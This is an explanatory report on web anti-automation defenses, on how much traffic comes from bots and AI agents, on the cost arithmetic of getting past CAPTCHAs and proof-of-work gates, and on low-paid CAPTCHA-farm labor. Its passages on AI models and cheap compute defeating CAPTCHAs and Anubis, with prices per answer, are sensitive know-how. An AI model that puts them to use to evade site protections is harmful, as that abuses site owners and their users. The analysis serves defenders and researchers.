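# Anti-Automation Defenses and AI Agents: Labor, Detection and Web Access

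## What are anti-automation defenses, and why do AI agents meet them?

Anti-automation defenses are technical and legal barriers that website owners use to stop software from using a site as people do, or to make such use difficult or expensive. Familiar examples are puzzles that require visitors to read warped letters or pick out traffic lights. Other defenses run in the background, scoring mouse movements or limiting how many pages one connection can load. Owners use them to prevent spam, logins with stolen passwords, mass copying of content and bulk buying. According to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), about 19% of the 29.9 million live business domains that the company crawled in September 2026 ran a commercial bot-defense product. These products were spread almost evenly across industries, although the company had expected them to cluster in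 finance and online retail.

A browsing agent is an AI system that operates a web browser to carry out a user's task. It meets these barriers because it works through pages that owners built for people. Suppose someone asks an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as sales open. The agent quickly loads the sales page, picks seats, fills in the form and pays. A scalper's bot, which buys tickets to resell at a profit, does the same. Sellers have reason to be wary of such bots. In *C-FRAME*, Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues captured 425,257 attacks on the puzzles and checks of 1,417 sites over 92 days, and ticket scalping was among the purposes they identified, in one case for a Taylor Swift concert in Brazil. The seller sees page requests, cursor movements and a card number, none of which reveals who wants the tickets or why. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark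 Report* (2026) likewise says that shopping assistants and fraud bots behave the same way but differ in intent.

### The main defenses

A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as typing out distorted letters. It relies on visitors being able to see or hear, and on some small task still separating people from programs. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original premise as economic, in that the test is a small burden for one person but a large one for anyone registering accounts at machine speed.

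Behavioral scoring estimates how likely a visit is to be automated, based on the visitor's browser and behavior, often without any puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 returns a score between 0 and 1, where a score near 1 means the visitor is probably a person, and Rijo reports that most sites use 0.5 as the cut-off. Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for a large part of the web, scores each request from 1 to 99, and the *Glossary* for its bot products defines 1 to 29 as "likely automated". This method relies on people scrolling, typing and moving a cursor in recognizably human ways, on ordinary devices and from connections with a clean history. Someone who navigates by keyboard or through a privacy tool may not fit this pattern and can become a false positive, meaning a person wrongly treated as automated.

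Nguyen and colleagues read the documentation of six such services and found that all six follow the same procedure. The site's page loads a script from the service, which records what the visitor does and sends the service a summary. The service computes a risk score and issues a token, a short-lived string that stands for that score. The site's server then sends the token and a secret key to the service and receives the verdict directly, so the visitor's browser cannot alter it. If there is no puzzle, the verdict may be only a probability, and the site owner decides how much risk to accept.

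Browser fingerprinting collects details such as screen size, fonts and graphics hardware, which together can distinguish one browser from many others. Site owners use it to recognize returning visitors and to spot configurations that people rarely have. The method relies on each person keeping a fairly stable and fairly common setup, and its results often feed into a behavioral score.

A rate limit caps the requests that one IP address or account can make in a given time. Sites that set these limits assume that people request pages about as fast as they read them and that each address serves one household. The second assumption is wrong for universities and mobile networks, where thousands of people share a few addresses.

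Proof of work makes the visitor's browser complete a computation before the page loads. One example is Anubis, which the developer Xe Iaso released in January 2025 and which the software projects GNOME and FFmpeg adopted. The browser tries numbers until the standard hash function SHA-256 gives an output that begins with a set number of zeros. Nobody knows a shortcut, so each additional binary zero doubles the average number of tries, while the server can check the answer in one step. The method relies only on a person opening few enough pages, on a fast enough device, to ignore the delay, and does not try to detect whether a human is present.

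Robots.txt is a file in which a site's owner states which crawlers should keep out. A crawler is a program that fetches many pages, for example for search or AI training. Belson (2025), in *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review*, likens the file to a "keep out" sign because it has no means of enforcement. Robots.txt is based on the assumption that people and crawlers are separate groups and that people need no such instructions. That distinction was not designed for an agent that visits one page on behalf of one person.

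Sites that require a log-in tie each visit to an account, assuming that a person needs only one and will take the trouble to open it. Terms of service are the contract for using a site, and they can forbid all automated access. They are written on the assumption that the user can read them, agree to them and be held responsible for breaking them.

An agent fits some of these assumptions and violates others. It can log in with its user's password, but its cursor movements may result in a poor behavioral score. It may also breach the site's terms of service even when it does only what the user could have done by hand.

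### From warped letters to scores

The earliest of these defenses used distorted text. In 1997 the search engine AltaVista put a distorted-text test on the page where anyone could submit a web address for indexing. Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford coined the name CAPTCHA at Carnegie Mellon University in 2000, short for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart. In a 2003 paper, they pointed out that anyone who broke such a test would have contributed to artificial intelligence research. From 2007, von Ahn's spin-off company, reCAPTCHA, had people transcribe scanned books by solving the tests, and Google bought the company in 2009.

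Machine learning made the text puzzles ineffective. Nguyen and colleagues attribute their decline to a series of published attacks and date Google's turn to "behavioral CAPTCHAs" to 2013–14. In December 2014 Google replaced the default puzzle with a checkbox labeled "I'm not a robot". The click itself proves little, so the service judged the visitor's behavior around it and usually required no puzzle. Version 3, released in October 2018, removed the checkbox too and left only the score.

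Cloudflare followed in 2022 with Turnstile, which also has no puzzle. The company marketed it as an alternative to CAPTCHAs, though Nguyen and colleagues found that it follows the same procedure as the others. Cloudflare reported that switching to Turnstile cut its own use of challenges by 91%. That same year, Apple introduced Private Access Tokens, which let a device's manufacturer vouch for the hardware so that sites don't have to infer anything from a visitor's behavior. By 2023, according to a survey that Nguyen and colleagues cite, fewer than 12% of the leading sites with CAPTCHAs still used text-based ones. In 2026 Cloudflare launched Precursor, which monitors entire browsing sessions instead of single checkpoints, according to The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web*.

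An AI agent that reads images well will solve a text puzzle, which depends on a single answer, but a behavioral score is based on everything the visitor does on the page.

### Crawlers, bots and agents

Site owners built most of these defenses against crawlers and scripted bots. A scripted bot follows instructions written in advance, such as checking a price every hour or buying four seats when a sale opens, while a browsing agent works out its own steps from what it finds on the page. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* separates browsing agents from AI assistants, which only fetch a page so that a chatbot can use it to answer a user's question. The two are easy to confuse in traffic statistics, where both can appear as activity on behalf of a user.

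The traffic a site receives from an agent depends on where the agent runs. A hosted agent runs on its operator's servers, so its requests usually arrive from a data center, alongside those of many other users. A local agent runs on the user's device, and its requests normally come over the user's own connection, perhaps from a browser where the user is already logged in. HUMAN Security instead sorts agents by product, into agentic browsers such as Perplexity's Comet and general-purpose agents such as ChatGPT Agent and OpenClaw. These categories only partly match the split between local and hosted agents, because people can run OpenClaw on their own machines.

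The operator is the company or person that runs the agent, and the user is the person it serves. In the ticket example, the buyer is the user and the AI company is the operator. Someone who runs an open-source agent on a laptop is both. Trusting one gives a site owner little reason to trust the other, because a reputable company may be serving a scalper, and an honest fan may be using an agent from an obscure company.

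Agents reach the pages where owners concentrate their defenses. In HUMAN Security's data for 2025, 77% of agent activity was on product and search pages, 8.8% on account pages, 5% on log-in steps and 2.3% at checkout. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) cites a study by Microsoft Clarity, a web analytics service, in which 25% of agents' sessions reached a checkout and 20% submitted a form. The two checkout figures are compatible because the first is a share of activity and the second a share of sessions, and a session that ends in a purchase may include dozens of other pages.

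### How much traffic is automated, and how much of it is agents

On June 3, 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bot traffic had overtaken human traffic for the first time and attributed this to the rapid growth of agents (Thubron, 2026, *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet*). Cloudflare put bots' share of traffic that week at 57.4%. Some coverage treated this as the share from agents alone. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026), for example, attributed 57.4% of all web traffic to "agentic bots".

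Cloudflare's figure for bot traffic is the share of requests with a bot score below 30, according to the *Glossary* for Radar, the company's public traffic dashboard. By default, Radar's chart covers only requests for HTML, the files that hold the text and structure of web pages. The figure combines search crawlers, price scrapers, monitoring tools and agents.

People still make most requests overall. Using the same Cloudflare data, TechnologyChecker put bots at 34.8% of all requests in June 2026 and 35.5% for July through September. Bots' share is probably lower by this measure because a person's browser fetches dozens of images, scripts and fonts with each HTML page, whereas a crawler often fetches only the page. Either denominator is defensible, but Prince's announcement was about the whole internet. flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* criticizes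 the announcement for this and calls it a sales pitch for Cloudflare's pay-to-crawl product. The complaint about the denominator is sound, but the accusation of lying goes further than the evidence (Prince also called the data "a bit messy").

The claim "for the first time" is also doubtful. Belson reports from Cloudflare's own data that bots unrelated to AI made half of all HTML requests at the start of 2025, seven percentage points more than people did, and that the gap reached 25 points in early June. On December 2, 2025, people made 47% of HTML requests and automated traffic of every kind made up the other 53%. Rynne Whitnah, an engineer quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?*, called the 2026 figure "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one".

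Other firms' totals differ because they have different customers and define bots differently. The security company Thales put automated traffic at 53% in its 2026 report, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*, but it measures the applications it defends, where abuse is concentrated. Known Agents finds that bots make 35% of visits across about 5,000 websites. An analyst told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, that there is no standard measure because no provider sees the whole web. A single firm's figure can also change for reasons unrelated to traffic. TechnologyChecker noticed that Cloudflare's bot share jumped by about two points on the same day, September 24, 2026, in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and suspects a change in classification.

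Most of the AI traffic within these totals comes from crawlers. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports that 52% of the crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare could identify in June 2026 were for AI training, and more than 36% came from crawlers that mix several purposes. The same post calls all non-human traffic "agent traffic", which may explain some of the confusion. Fetches in response to a user's request made up 3.66% of AI crawling in the third quarter, according to TechnologyChecker, and many of those only supply a chatbot with an answer. The data firm 51Degrees put AI bots at 13% of web traffic in September (Benjamin, 2026, *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*), but that figure also covers AI bots in general.

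The numbers for agents alone are far smaller. HUMAN Security found that agent traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, from a very low base, but still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, and AI-driven traffic is itself only a fraction of all traffic. The best current estimate of agents' share of all visitors comes from Packer's detection service, Telltale Bot. It observed 9.8 million visitors in the 30 days to November 28, 2026, and classified 0.2% as agents, meaning AI assistants that operate a real browser for someone, and 44% as other kinds of bots. Excluding those other bots, agents were about one visitor in 300.

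The service was only two months old and had a few dozen customers, most of whom presumably signed up because they had trouble with bots. It counts only the agents it recognizes, so it may miss local agents whose activity resembles their users' ordinary browsing. On the other hand, a company that sells agent detection has no commercial reason to report that agents are scarce. Packer's check against the Clarity study also suggests a low share. Clarity recorded 5.2 million agent sessions across 230,511 sites and apps, or about 23 each. That is roughly 0.05% of traffic if the average site had 50,000 sessions a month, or 0.25% if it had 10,000. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that agents made up well under 1% of visitors. Clarity also saw agent sessions grow by 88% in three weeks, but Packer declines to extrapolate from that rate.

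## How does a barrier work as a price on automation?

Site owners keep using CAPTCHAs even though software can solve many of them and anyone can hire people to solve the rest. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied the services that sell solved CAPTCHAs and argued that the test is more an economic barrier than a technical one. Even an easy CAPTCHA works against a spammer if passing it costs more than the spammer would earn.

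### Value, cost and success rate

A simple inequality expresses the argument. Let *V* be the money that one successful access brings in, *c* the cost of one attempt and *p* the share of attempts that succeed. Someone who succeeds half the time needs two attempts per success on average, so each success costs *c*/*p*. Automation continues as long as

*V* > *c*/*p*.

A site owner can end automated abuse by raising the cost of each attempt, lowering the success rate, or reducing the value of a success, for instance by closing abusive accounts sooner.

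If a spammer buys CAPTCHA solutions at $1 per thousand to open webmail accounts, each solution costs $0.001. Motoyama and colleagues put the revenue from spam at about $0.00001 per message, so a new account breaks even after about 100 messages. The spammer loses money if the provider closes the account before then, but an account that survives for 10,000 messages earns 10 cents, of which the CAPTCHA took 1%. The CAPTCHA by itself deters only the least profitable abuse, but it gives the provider's other checks some time to work. That time shrinks as solutions get cheaper. At 50 cents per thousand, the provider has to catch the account within 50 messages to keep the spammer from making a profit.

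The paper's other calculation compares software with human labor. Suppose a program to solve one kind of CAPTCHA costs $10,000 to develop and gets 30% of puzzles right, while human solvers charge $0.50 per thousand, a price that depends on very low wages. The same $10,000 would buy 20 million human solutions, so the program has to solve that many puzzles correctly to pay for itself, which takes over 65 million attempts at 30% accuracy. Even this calculation favors the program, because it ignores the cost of running it and the attention that tens of millions of wrong answers would attract.

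### Why redesign once favored defenders

The $10,000 is a fixed cost, so its effect on the cost per access depends on how many accesses the buyer can spread it over. If development costs *F* and the program delivers *N* successes before it stops working, the inequality becomes *V* > *c*/*p* + *F*/*N*. A site owner who changes the puzzle reduces *N*. If a redesign came after 2 million successes, development alone would have cost $5 per thousand successes, ten times the price of human labor. A new font or a different kind of distortion might force the solver's developer to start again. A company that supplied CAPTCHAs to many sites could spread the cost of a redesign over all of them.

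Redesigning a puzzle never had much effect on human solvers, who could read the new version without any development work. A redesign could make software uncompetitive, but it could not raise the price of each access above what human solvers charged.

General-purpose AI models now have the same advantage as those workers. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) cites specialized programs that solve reCAPTCHA v2 with over 83% accuracy, and general models that solve unfamiliar types of CAPTCHA without retraining. For someone using a general model, *F* is close to zero and *N* hardly matters. A new design that is hard for current models still helps the defender, but only until a better model comes out. AI companies will have paid to develop that model for other reasons, so the attacker gets the improvement for free.

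### What an answer costs at current model prices

The remaining cost is the charge for each attempt, which AI companies bill in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) gave eight language models 100 newly generated reading-comprehension questions. The models answered 96.5% correctly, using 1,647 tokens on average. This gives a sense of scale for short puzzles, but the questions are not CAPTCHAs (they are meant to let agents in and keep simple scripts out), and an image puzzle could take more or fewer tokens.

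The table uses 2026 list prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and Google's price list for developers. Output tokens cost five to eight times as much as input tokens, so each range runs from the cost if all 1,647 tokens were input to the cost if all were output.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 / $1.50 | $0.41–$2.47 |
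| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 / $2.50 | $0.49–$4.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $1.65–$8.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $3.29–$16.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $6.59–$32.94 |

Most of these figures are above the $0.50 to $1 that human solvers charged in 2010. At the top of Haiku's range, the spammer would need to send about 824 messages from the webmail account to break even, instead of 100. A commercial model at list price is an expensive way to solve puzzles for bulk abuse that earns a thousandth of a cent at a time, though people who run open models on their own hardware may pay less.

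The change is larger for small buyers, who can get ten answers from Haiku for at most about 8 cents without first developing a program. Even at that upper price, $10,000 buys about 1.2 million answers, so a custom solver is worth building only for someone who needs more than that from a single puzzle design. Frequent redesigns make that number harder to reach, which pushes attackers toward general models.

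Browsing agents cost even more to run, which makes them hard to deter with small charges. According to Anthropic, the standard set of browser tools adds about 6,600 input tokens to a request. With Sonnet 5.5, those tokens cost 1.3 cents, or about a tenth as much if they are already cached, not counting the pages and screenshots the model has to read. An agent buying concert tickets may therefore spend more on one step than a spammer in 2010 spent on a CAPTCHA solution. Another fraction of a cent will not deter a user to whom the purchase is worth several dollars.

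### Puzzles that use up tokens

*Perceptual Gaps* (2026) proposes tasks that stay trivial for people but take a model so much computation that the token bill for a request exceeds what the bot's operator earns from it. The hypothesis is that this expense could deter large-scale automation even if models learned to solve the tasks.

Kumar and colleagues built and tested a version for agents called "reasoning gates", in which a language model writes clues from fields such as physics and art history, and the first letters of the answers spell a hidden word. In the most lopsided case, the solving model used about 46,000 tokens and the writing model about 4,900, which the paper reports as a ratio of 9.2. The average ratio for reasoning models was 6.4.

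At $5 per million tokens, that extreme case would cost the visitor 23 cents and the site about 2.5 cents. Few sites earn 2.5 cents from a page view, and the paper acknowledges that generation costs more than desired and that small sites may be unable to afford it. The gates also shut out people. Only two of ten human attempts succeeded without internet access and six of ten with it, taking about 11 minutes on average, while agents using a browser succeeded every time in under five minutes. A site would need a separate entrance for human visitors, such as a log-in.

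Any barrier that takes a fixed number of tokens to pass also becomes cheaper to pass as model prices fall. Anthropic still lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. The same number of tokens from Opus 5.5 costs 73% less. A site could respond with harder puzzles, but it would have to write and test them.

### The defender's budget

For a site owner, a defense is worth having if the abuse it prevents would have cost more than the fees, the lost customers and any further checks. The damage from an access can be far greater than its value to the attacker. A spam message that earns a thousandth of a cent may waste several seconds of each recipient's time. In such cases a small charge can prevent a lot of harm, because it only has to exceed what the attacker earns.

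Fees range from nothing to a charge for each request checked. Anubis is free software, and *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes Cloudflare's Bot Fight Mode, which is also free and gives suspicious visitors a computational puzzle. Losing customers can cost a service more than the fee. Suppose a shop has a million visits a month and 20,000 purchases, with a $10 margin on each. If a CAPTCHA makes one buyer in 200 give up, the shop loses $1,000 a month. A fee of $1 per thousand checks brings the total to $2,000. The CAPTCHA is worth keeping only if it prevents at least that much in losses from abuse. This total leaves out the time spent by everyone who solves the CAPTCHA and stays, which doesn't appear in the shop's accounts.

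If the shop challenged only the riskiest tenth of visits, and buyers were no more common there than elsewhere, its lost sales would fall to $100. That saving is a good reason to use behavioral scores to decide which visits to challenge. But the scoring also costs money, and its false positives concentrate the friction on a minority of customers.

Stronger checks, such as a staff review or a code sent to a phone, cost more per use and annoy more people. Motoyama and colleagues saw the CAPTCHA as a cheap first filter that lets a site use these checks less often. On this view, a CAPTCHA that half of attackers can pass may still be worth using because it halves the number of accounts that staff have to investigate. It is no longer worth using when nearly all attackers pass and it still drives away as many customers.

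### Proof of work

To avoid losing customers, a site can use proof of work, which takes up the visitor's computing power instead of their attention. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed it in 1992 as a remedy for junk email. Each sender would have to complete a negligible computation for every message, which would add up to a prohibitive amount for anyone sending millions.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They put the cost of running a spammer's computer at no more than $1 a day. Spammers then charged around 0.005 cents per message, so a machine had to send 20,000 messages a day to cover its costs. A puzzle that took 4.3 seconds would limit the machine to that number. But advertisers of high-margin goods could afford to pay much more, and spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per message. At that price, 2,000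 messages a day would be enough, so the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, well below the limit of 2,000. But spammers would buy fast machines while everyone else used what they had. After allowing for this, Laurie and Clayton found that the limit was only about eight times normal use. Spammers could also use other people's infected computers, whose processing time cost them nothing. If they controlled a million of these, keeping spam to 1% of email would require a puzzle that took 346 seconds to solve, which would limit each computer to only about four times normal use.

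Ordinary senders vary by more than that. According to one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, the limits would have blocked some legitimate email from 0.6% to 1.6% of customers. If applied hour by hour, they would have affected 5% to 13%. Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email was not viable, and that a workable scheme would need a gap of many orders of magnitude between what legitimate users and abusers can do.

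Such a gap exists on the web, where a person may read 50 pages of a site in a day and a crawler may fetch a million. The difficulty is that computation is now extremely cheap. In *Anubis* (2025), the security researcher Tavis Ormandy estimated how much computing a crawler needs to get past the program of that name. At the default setting, a browser needs about 65,000 tries on average to find a solution, and the smallest virtual machine Google offers, which is free, makes about 2 million tries a second. One solution admits a visitor for a week. Ormandy assumed that 11,508 sites used Anubis, one for each user who had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub, and found that a crawler could get a week's access to all of them with six minutes of computing.

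Some crawlers solve a new puzzle for each page instead of keeping their pass for the week, which takes much more computation. By Ormandy's figures, such a crawler would still get through about 32 puzzles a second, or 2.8 million pages a day, on that one free machine. To make each page cost $0.001, the price of a CAPTCHA solution in 2010, a puzzle would have to occupy a $1-a-day computer for 86 seconds, which is longer than almost any human reader would wait.

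The same arithmetic undercuts the claim in *NGCaptcha* (2025) that the computing time its CAPTCHA requires "fundamentally disrupts the economics" of large attacks. The CAPTCHA combines image puzzles with proof of work that takes a user's browser one to two seconds, and the paper estimates that 100,000 challenges would take several days of computing time. At two seconds each, they would take 2.3 days, which adds about 2 cents per thousand challenges on a computer that costs $1 a day. Any protection the design offers must therefore come mainly from its images.

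In the Hacker News discussion of flexagoon's *You Don't Need Anubis*, a commenter called tptacek explained why proof of work suits some uses better than others. Someone guessing passwords makes millions of wrong guesses for every right one and must do the work for each guess, whereas the account's owner usually does it once. In the inequality, the guesser's *p* is tiny, so even a small *c* adds up to a large total for each success. A crawler gets a useful page almost every time, so its *p* is close to 1 and its total for each useful page is close to *c*.

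Defenders of Anubis reply that it is meant to make bad behavior more expensive. In *anubis works*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, one of them points out that the troublesome crawlers pose as browsers and keep changing their IP addresses. A bot that identifies itself or keeps one address largely avoids the puzzle, but the site can then apply ordinary rate limits to it. This argument is stronger than the one about computing bills because it requires only that disguised crawling cost slightly more than honest crawling. But it does not show that the difference would change how a well-funded company crawls. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* reports that, according to Anubis's own documentation, proof of work should supplement stronger methods such as fingerprinting.

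The objection about fairness is harder to answer. Ormandy notes that Anubis's forums are full of complaints from people with limited devices, while AI companies have data centers full of processors. The same disparity existed in 2004, when a puzzle that took 10 seconds on a fast PC could take an hour on a Palm Pilot, a handheld organizer. Kumar and colleagues reject proof of work for agents partly because anyone with graphics processors or a network of hijacked computers can solve the puzzles easily. Proof of work delays visitors with the most hardware the least, so a site that makes its puzzles hard enough to slow a data center will lose its readers with old phones first.

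One way to reduce the disadvantage of slow devices is to change the puzzle. Memory speeds differ less between devices than processor speeds do, and Laurie and Clayton cite memory-based puzzles that reduced the gap between the slowest and fastest machines to a factor of four. Anubis's default puzzle still depends on the processor. Another way is to exempt most people from the puzzle. Laurie and Clayton expected schemes that exempted known senders to be complex and fragile, but Bot Fight Mode works in a similar way by giving puzzles only to suspicious traffic. Someone with an old phone then has no puzzle to solve unless the system mistakes them for a bot, in which case they may wait longer than a bot would.

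## Who is paid to solve CAPTCHAs, and how much?

A CAPTCHA farm sells CAPTCHA solutions produced by low-paid human workers. The customer, who might be a spammer in need of email accounts, pays a retailer that sells solutions by the thousand. The retailer sends each puzzle to a worker site, where people log in and answer one puzzle after another, and then passes the answer back to the customer. The retailer may also run the worker site. In *How Secure is Your Website?*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2023) examined five retailers and found that only 2Captcha recruited workers on its own website. Four of the five advertised human labor as a selling point.

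The trade is fairly open. Dan Woods, head of intelligence at the security company F5, joined 2Captcha in 2021 as a worker and a customer, and needed only an email address to start work. He thought the business was "not really" illegal, because the customer commits any crime and the retailer can claim not to know what the solutions are for.

### What the work pays

The first detailed figures on pay come from *Re: CAPTCHAs*, the 2010 study whose economic argument appears in the previous section. Over about five months, the researchers bought solutions from eight retailers for puzzles used by 25 popular websites. They also signed up as workers to observe the job, but forwarded the puzzles they received to a competing retailer to avoid solving them for spammers themselves. The retailers got more than 70% of the puzzles right on most sites, usually within 20 seconds.

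In 2007, employers offered workers as much as $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs solved. By 2010 the rate was between $0.50 and $1. *Dirty Jobs*, a 2011 paper by Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues, found the same decline in seven years of job postings on Freelancer.com, where buyers hire workers by the task. Postings for CAPTCHA work increased while the typical price fell to about $1 per thousand. This suggests that the supply of willing workers grew faster than demand, which is plausible because the job requires only a computer and little training.

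One worker site published a list of its 100 best-paid workers, who averaged a little over $100 a month. Even at $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs, earning $100 requires solving 100,000 of them, which takes about 280 to 360 hours at 10 to 13 seconds each. That is far more than a full-time worker's monthly hours, so several people may have shared some of these accounts.

To find out where the workers lived, the researchers sent the retailers some puzzles with instructions in many languages and others that required the solver to type the local time. The answers suggested that the workers lived mainly in low-wage parts of Asia, including China and India, and in Eastern Europe. Jin and colleagues later found, from statistics that one retailer displays, that far fewer of its workers were online between 18:00 and midnight UTC. It is night in Southeast Asia during those hours, which hints that workers live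 there.

A piece rate is easier to judge as an hourly wage. If a worker earns *r* dollars per thousand solutions and spends *t* seconds on each, the hourly wage is 3.6*r*/*t* dollars. That is 14 cents at $0.50 per thousand and 13 seconds each, or 36 cents at $1 per thousand and 10 seconds each. Both figures assume that the worker never makes a mistake, takes a break or waits for the next puzzle.

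Pay was no better in later reports. Woods earned $0.00665 for solving 22 text puzzles. At the time, 2Captcha paid $0.30 per thousand text puzzles and $1.01 per thousand reCAPTCHAs, and Woods calculated that 11 hours of non-stop work would earn $1.20 from text puzzles or $2.02 from reCAPTCHAs. In 2023, Jin and colleagues reported that 2Captcha paid $0.26 per thousand text puzzles and $1 per thousand image puzzles.

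| Year | Type of CAPTCHA | Pay per 1,000 | Seconds each | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Text | $0.50–$1.00 | 10–13 | $0.14–$0.36 |
| 2021 | Text | $0.30 | about 10 | $0.11 |
| 2021 | reCAPTCHA | $1.01 | about 20 | $0.18 |
| 2023 | Images | $1.00 | 20–40 | $0.09–$0.18 |

The 2021 times are calculated from Woods's daily totals. The 2023 times are how long customers waited for an answer, including any delay in finding a free worker, so hourly pay that year may have been somewhat higher than the table shows.

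Woods found the work tedious. The site gave tiny raises to people who typed faster, and workers who were slow or made too many errors risked losing their place. The site also told recruits that the job would help them learn English.

### What the customers want

In 2010 a worker usually saw only a picture of distorted text, with little sign of where it came from. Behavioral CAPTCHAs changed this, because the worker's software now needs the identity of the site the customer is trying to enter. Nguyen and colleagues used this to study the customers, running four simulated worker accounts at two farms, 2Captcha and 9kw, for 92 days between March and August 2023. The accounts recorded the target of each of the 425,257 requests but never solved a puzzle.

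Farms charged $1 to $4 per thousand solutions at the time, about the same as in 2010. At those prices, all the requests in the study would have cost customers $425 to $1,700 in total.

Three of the researchers spent more than 200 hours working out what the customers wanted from the sites that received at least five requests. They identified 34 purposes and put them into four groups.

| Group | Requests | Share | Most common purpose |
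|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and scams | 327,242 | 78% | Automating social media accounts |
| Abuse (gaining an unfair advantage) | 66,549 | 16% | Downloading pirated files |
| Gray or benign | 9,892 | 2% | Downloading government data |
| Fraud | 8,084 | 2% | Inflating plays on streaming services |

The remaining 2% had no identified purpose. Twitter received about 255,000 requests, most of them attempts to create fake accounts. The data come from two farms over three months, so a few large customers could have shifted these shares considerably.

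The number of requests is a poor guide to the harm. Only 21 targeted websites for claiming money from class-action settlements, including a $23 million settlement with Google, and they arrived just before the claim deadlines. At $4 per thousand, those 21 solutions would have cost about 8 cents. Other customers tried to get into the unemployment benefit systems of Texas and Georgia. Some booked scarce appointments, such as British driving tests and Spanish visa interviews, which bot users often resell. Another 6,739 requests targeted Amazon Flex, where some delivery drivers use bots to take shifts before other low-paid workers can.

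A few customers had better reasons, such as downloading government-published court and tax records or, in 19 requests, trying to have personal details removed from people-search sites. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell how many of the attempts succeeded, since a site may accept the CAPTCHA answer and still detect the bot by other means.

### The market in verified accounts

Many customers buy CAPTCHA solutions to make accounts, while others buy the accounts directly. *Dirty Jobs* solicited bids on Freelancer.com, and workers offered Hotmail accounts for 0.7 cents each and Gmail or Facebook accounts for 7 cents. A phone-verified Craigslist account cost $4.25, as much as 4,250 CAPTCHA solutions cost at the time. Retail shops sold phone-verified Gmail accounts for 25 to 30 cents.

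Phone checks can raise the price of accounts. Craigslist began requiring them for some categories of classified ads in March 2008. By the end of that year, a verified account cost about $4, and in October 2009 the price briefly passed $5 before settling between $2 and $3. Phone checks are a much larger obstacle to spammers than any CAPTCHA, but according to the study, services did not require them everywhere mainly because they inconvenienced users.

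According to *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, a presentation by Google researchers, the phone numbers come from the same places as the CAPTCHA solutions because of "socio-economic disparity". Buyers paid about 20 cents for each texted verification code. A SIM card cost 14 to 42 cents, so its owner could recover the cost with at most three codes.

Verifying a fake account is still cheap. In December 2025 the University of Cambridge launched an index that tracks the cost of fake-account verifications on more than 500 platforms in every country. Min (2025) reports that prices start at 8 cents. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* gives average prices of 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and Instagram, and 12 cents for Amazon. Verification costs $1.02 on WhatsApp and 89 cents on Telegram, and on both apps other people can see the user's phone number. Prices rise before national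 elections. Even the cheapest verification costs as much as 20 to 80 CAPTCHA solutions.

Much less of this money may go to labor. In the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the suppliers are "SIM farms" that mass-produce fake accounts. A SIM farm needs cards and equipment but no one to read each message, so moving from CAPTCHAs to phone checks probably shifts income from workers to hardware owners.

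Estimates of the CAPTCHA-solving market's size are rough. *Demystifying the Underground Ecosystem of Account Registration Bots* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a range of $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year, but this includes phone codes and services that supply fresh IP addresses as well as CAPTCHA solving. Later work sometimes cites the range as the size of the CAPTCHA-solving market alone.

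DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) reports that shops openly selling accounts have seen "continued expansion" since its previous report in December 2024. Okta, which sells log-in software, traced a wave of fraudulent sign-ups in late 2025 to a criminal network based in Vietnam. Some of those sign-ups were for SMS pumping, a fraud in which the fraudster gets a company to send verification texts to phone numbers that earn a share of the message fee.

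### Are AI models replacing the workers?

Software has taken over part of the work of solving CAPTCHAs, but nobody appears to have published a count of the workers for 2025 or 2026. The evidence is indirect and comes from prices and response times.

The change had begun by 2023. One of the five retailers that Jin and colleagues tested advertised that it used only AI, and its fast, steady response times convinced them that it did. It charged between $0.40 and $2 per thousand CAPTCHAs and was the cheapest of the five for every type.

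Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, tested seven retailers and found prices from $0.10 to $5 per thousand CAPTCHAs. Some retailers usually answered within about 10 seconds, which the researchers consider a sign of automation. Others took 40 to 90 seconds, which is consistent with either human workers or software that operates a real browser. The retailer that charged 10 cents per thousand cannot be paying people even the 26 cents that 2Captcha paid for text puzzles in 2023. It was also the slowest on the most common type of puzzle, so a slow answer is weak evidence of a human worker.

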